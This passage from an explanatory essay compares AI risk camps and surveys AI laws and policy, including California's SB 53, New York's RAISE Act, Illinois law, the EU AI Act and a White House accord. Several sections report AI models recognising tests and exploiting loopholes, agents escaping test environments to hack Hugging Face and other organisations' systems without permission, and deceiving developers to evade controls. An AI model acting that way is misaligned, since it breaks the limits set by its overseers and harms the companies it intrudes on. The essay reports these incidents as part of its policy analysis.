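Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and training gets cheaper every year, so they expect enforcement to keep getting harsher. Relying on nonproliferation also leaves society exposed if somebody leaks or steals a model.

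### Does restriction concentrate power?

Licences and bans on open models leave fewer companies in the market, and their staff may become the only people able to study the most advanced systems closely. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The introduction to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, an interview with the safety researcher David Krueger, warns that enforcing limits on AI would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and would favour politically connected firms.

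That worry has precedent. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

But power can also concentrate when governments do nothing. Gebru and colleagues complained about this concentration in 2023, when few rules on AI existed. The effect of regulation depends on the measure. A licence that only rich companies can afford protects them from competitors, while an audit that applies only to the largest developers holds them accountable. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

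The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. He thinks extraordinary action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products, is justified because new models can have abilities that surprise even their developers. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

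They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for AI to spread slowly through the economy, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Testing before release could give defenders a head start. But they argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments should use those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

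This works if defenders can use the time well. Software offers some encouragement. Programs that find security flaws have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but defenders adopted them too and used their better access to their own systems. However, a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine takes much longer. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* says it is hard to tell whether AI favours attackers or defenders, so there is no strong evidence for either free release or restriction.

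The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. Resilience also depends on working institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that even gradual improvements in AI can weaken people's influence over those institutions. If voters lose that influence, a country can hardly rely on them to correct problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with an order. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. They may be right, but a cruder measure that governments can carry out might lower the risk more than a plan they keep failing to carry out.

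### One attack from start to finish

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to combine the two approaches. They describe a chain of events in which somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, and somebody uses it, causing an initial harm and then wider damage. Restrictions act on development and spread, while the measures they call adaptation act later in the chain. Of these, avoidance makes harmful use less common, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

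One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write personalized emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. He wants to trick somebody into giving him access to weapon designs, which he plans to sell to a foreign government.

**Avoidance.** The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find. The police make punishment likely enough to put criminals off.

**Defence.** Employees learn to recognize such emails, and software warns them about suspicious ones. Only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and they need a colleague's approval.

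As a remedy, the company has put false designs among the real ones, so the buyer can't tell which to trust. The government also gives engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, who may need their know-how to build the weapon.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use the example of fraudulent emails to show why restricting the model isn't enough. A model that writes a persuasive message lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief. Blocking all such messages would stop a lot of honest work.

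The layers multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million. If avoidance removes a fifth of the attempts, defence cuts the success rate to 1% and remedy halves the damage, the loss falls to

800 × 0.01 × $0.5 million = $4 million

If AI then makes attempts ten times as common, the loss returns to $40 million, so adaptation has to keep up with the technology.

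No remedy is possible after extinction, so only avoidance, defence and restrictions on the AI itself can protect against it. This is the best reason for people on Bostrom's side to put prevention first. Remedy matters much more if civilization collapses but people survive, because stored food, spare parts and backup power could determine whether they can rebuild.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same method to a gradual loss of control. Governments could bar AI from some high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as they bar new medicines until they have been tested. They could require human approval for others, as a 2023 American bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. As a remedy, an agency could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as regulators break up monopolies. This remedy assumes that the agency is still more powerful than those systems.

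Bernardi and colleagues want restrictions as well as adaptation. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government would have to watch more and more developers. They therefore recommend releasing advanced models in stages, which restricts access for a while so that people have time to adapt.

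### Five measures compared

Bostrom, Floridi, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss all five measures in this table. Where they don't, the entries follow from their arguments.

| Measure | Bostrom | Floridi | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, to notice dangerous behaviour early | Yes, to find out which systems hurt people | Yes, because too little is known about how AI fails |
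| Independent audits | Yes, if a bad result can delay a launch | Yes, mainly for systems in use | Yes, with legal protection for researchers |
| Bias testing | Fair, but does little to prevent extinction | High priority | High priority, since discrimination is a more likely harm than a takeover |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | Yes, though it might not stop a superintelligence | Yes, because attacks already happen | Yes, one of the best investments |
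| A pause | Perhaps, if it is short and well timed | No, because it delays useful AI for an implausible reason | No, apart from short limits on access |

Making infrastructure more resilient is the easiest preparation to agree on. Much of the benefit doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, because a hospital needs backup power whether a storm, a criminal or a rogue AI cuts the electricity.

Everyone can also support incident reporting, but they may disagree about what counts as an incident. People who fear a takeover would badly want to know when a model deceives its testers, even if the testers catch it and nobody gets hurt. A lending program that slightly disadvantages one ethnic group may ruin lives without producing any single event to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* uses the Hugging Face hack to show that the European legal duty to report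 has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported.

Audits raise the same difficulty, because looking for discrimination takes different skills from looking for hidden goals. Audits can also give false comfort. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe still passes any given test 80% of the time.

The two views disagree about bias testing only in how much priority to give it. Bostrom has no reason to oppose it, but someone who follows his maxipok rule would fund almost any safety work first. The conflict over a pause is sharper, because a government can't both pause development and let it continue.

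Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise often fails because defence against a superintelligence might require central control of AI, while defence against people who misuse AI might require making it widely available. A government that partly restricts open models could create a market with few companies and still fail to keep dangerous systems from spreading.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

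Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two camps cooperate where they can without resolving their deeper disagreements. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they need to act before they can settle their differences of principle. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since its supporters held very different beliefs about where rights come from.

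Stix and Maas propose four subjects for cooperation: publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that manipulates what people see and believe. Two people could vote for the same law against such manipulation, one because companies exploit their customers today and the other for fear that a future regime could use it to fix its values permanently.

Stix and Maas compare three older technologies to show the benefits of unity. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few clear goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy. These cases make it plausible that politicians listen less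 to experts who seem to be competing interest groups, but three cases can't show how much of the difference was due to unity.

The debate over *AI as Normal Technology* has already produced an agreement of this kind. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the theory but says its policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI isn't normal, countries must not slow their defences while their enemies improve their attacks. In Lawfare, two legal scholars make a similar case for joint regulation, arguing that many rules for present harms are also first steps towards governing more advanced systems.

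Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has drawbacks. It can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. It can also be too vague to matter. Everybody can endorse "responsible AI", but a certification scheme with named safety tests would change what companies do.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) would rather have the camps discuss their differences using the methods companies use to manage risk. They place each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact. In their rough example, extinction is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a lower impact. An organization can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it (by buying insurance, for instance) or stop the activity that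 causes it. The response should be in proportion to the risk. They point out that a chemical company can prevent spills this year and also plan for the day its whole business model becomes unworkable.

The method makes it harder to treat one danger as a reason to dismiss the other. But Sætra and Danaher recognize that some critics will refuse to take part. Emily Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Critics who think the choice of which risks to discuss is already political would see accepting a grid that includes extinction as conceding too much.

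### When the budget is fixed

Suppose a regulator has $10 million, and both camps agree to spend $4 million of it on incident reporting. The remaining $6 million could pay for 60 bias audits at $100,000 each, three thorough tests of dangerous capabilities at $2 million each, or a mix in which each capability test replaces 20 audits.

An incompletely theorized agreement can't settle this, because the camps reached it by setting aside the reasons they would need to compare the two. Stix and Maas warn against assuming that one side can gain public attention only at the other's expense. That is good advice when a joint campaign could win a bigger budget, but it doesn't help an official decide how to divide a fixed budget.

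The grid doesn't settle it either, because it shows that extinction and discrimination are both serious but doesn't rank an unlikely disaster against a common injustice. If the official puts numbers on each axis and multiplies them, she is comparing expected values again, with the same disputes about probability and whose lives count. Sætra and Danaher hope that discussion might resolve such cases, perhaps by showing that resources are less scarce than people think. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since months of structured discussion barely moved the two sides' estimates.

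She can move money away from weak options without deciding which danger is worse, for example if a second capability test would mostly repeat the first, or if the next 20 audits would cover software that hardly anyone uses. Once the remaining options on both sides are good, she has to choose between them, and in a democracy she should have to explain that choice to the people who will bear the risk.

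## Which harms laws and public bodies now address

Legislators writing AI laws have already had to decide which harms to cover and how serious a harm must be before anyone has a duty to act. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers only events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. No legislature has set its threshold nearly that high, and some laws apply when software might treat a single job applicant unfairly.

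### Fifty people or a billion dollars

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law aimed at catastrophes from the most powerful AI models. It applies to "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

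- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Fifty people are about one in 160 million of those now alive. A chemical attack on one railway station could meet the law's definition, as extinction would. People can therefore support the law without believing in superintelligence. Floridi, for example, worries about criminals who use AI to find weaknesses in software.

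The definition also differs from Bostrom's in the kind of harm it covers. He counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it takes over without killing anyone. Under SB 53, an AI that evades control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could cause enough deaths, injuries or damage. The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it wouldn't cover the federal government lawfully using AI to make itself impossible to remove.

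New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the act, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Without that rule, an incident that only frightened investors could pass the $1 billion mark. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

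All three states require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. These developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
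| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

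None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a company has to stop. Each company chooses its own thresholds and describes them in its framework, and New York can fine a company that breaks its own rules. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see unredacted documents and can't have a financial stake in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, and how good its internal controls are, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*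 (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured person can't sue under it.

### Near misses

The three states count the same four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, the third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

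Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm, but it must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's agents probably did not cause a critical safety incident when they escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, unless they also deceived OpenAI in a way that met both conditions.

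There is almost no public evidence yet about whether companies comply. Two of the laws have not taken effect, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state's first yearly summary will give only anonymized totals.

The laws also cover few models so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used in training, not how dangerous a model is. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

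### Both kinds of harm in one European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both dangerous general-purpose models and everyday uses of AI. Its rules for the most powerful models concern "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the number of people the model reaches or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products that companies build on the model.

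This definition includes no number of deaths or sum of money. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. An explanatory passage gives biological weapons and models that escape human control as examples of systemic risk, but also discrimination and disinformation. Another example, an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, is much closer to Kasirzadeh's concern than anything in the American definition.

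Developers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of the four, although companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. The code therefore puts more emphasis on catastrophic risks than the Act does.

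Other parts of the Act deal directly with present harms. It bans some practices, including social scoring, collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. It classes many other uses as high-risk, such as helping to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible.

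These duties depend on the software's purpose, not on how many people it hurts. The largest fines are also for present harms. The maximum fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover or €35 million for a banned practice, and 3% or €15 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, whichever is higher in each case. The high-risk rules have been harder to put into practice. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main ones for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

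### Laws on biased decisions

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

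impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.5. The city does not set a ratio below which an employer must stop using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Like the state laws on frontier models, Local Law 144 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

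Many employers seem not to disclose even that. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported finding only 18 published audits among 391 employers. They couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller found that enforcement was weak. City officials had found one problem among the 32 companies they reviewed, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

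Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they kept negotiating. The 2024 text therefore shows what legislators first wanted better than it shows what employers must do now.

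### A narrower international report

Governments also influence which harms get attention when they commission research. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on general-purpose AI with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They sort the risks by cause:

| Category | Risks covered |
|---|---|
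| Malicious use | Fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs and on people's autonomy |

"Systemic" has a different meaning here than in the EU Act, where a biological weapon can also be a systemic risk.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, and they point to a United Nations scientific panel that considers broader concerns. Critics who fear distraction from present harms can fairly cite this as an official body narrowing its agenda. But the report still covers fraud, intimate images made without consent, and lost jobs, so it hasn't abandoned present harms to focus on extinction. Whether the dropped subjects get less attention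 overall depends on what the UN panel does with them.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to recognize when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

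Several companies have since reported models that got out of test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. These incidents are much less serious than a system nobody can stop, but they show that developers' existing barriers can fail, which was harder to demonstrate when the report came out.

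### The White House accord

The incidents also led to a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed on 29 September 2026. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control: companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone.

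The risks it lists include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino mentions no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so this commitment covers escapes like the Hugging Face hack, which the state laws probably don't require companies to report. He doesn't mention discrimination or lost jobs.

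The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set basic in-house standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check that the company is keeping to the accord |

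Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Amodei's description is more accurate, since a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. But California bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have these controls might break that law.

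### What falls between the laws

European legislators addressed both sets of harms in one law. In the United States, different governments have addressed different harms. Three states share a definition of catastrophe, while a city and another state tried to reduce biased decisions. The number of new laws is a poor guide to priorities, because discrimination and fraud were illegal before anyone used AI for them. The table shows how the AI laws apply to some of the harms that worry each side.

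| Harm | Three state laws on frontier models | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software turns away qualified applicants from one ethnic group | Not covered | High-risk use |
| Criminals clone voices and rob thousands of people separately | Not covered | Duty to label deepfakes, which criminals can ignore |
| An AI agent escapes a test and hacks a company, but nobody gets hurt | Probably no duty to report | Duty to report in some cases |
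| Terrorists use a frontier model to make a deadly pathogen | Covered | Systemic risk |
| Terrorists use a small, specialized model instead | Not covered | No systemic-risk duties |
| People gradually lose their jobs and political influence to AI | Not covered | Covered only in part, through rules on particular uses |
| An army uses AI to choose targets | Lawful federal activity excluded | Military use excluded |
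| A misaligned frontier model kills everyone | Covered | Systemic risk |

Several of the gaps in American law exist because the harm must come from a single incident. This requirement makes the law easier to enforce, since a regulator can more easily prove what caused one disaster than what caused a slow decline. But it excludes most of the process Kasirzadeh describes, up to the final collapse, and almost all of gradual disempowerment.

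These AI laws have a gap where governments use AI themselves. The EU Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. Other laws still apply, including the laws of war. But the AI laws do little about two dangers that the opposing camps take seriously: the automated targeting Floridi warns about, and the permanent dictatorship Bostrom describes, if the state itself creates it.
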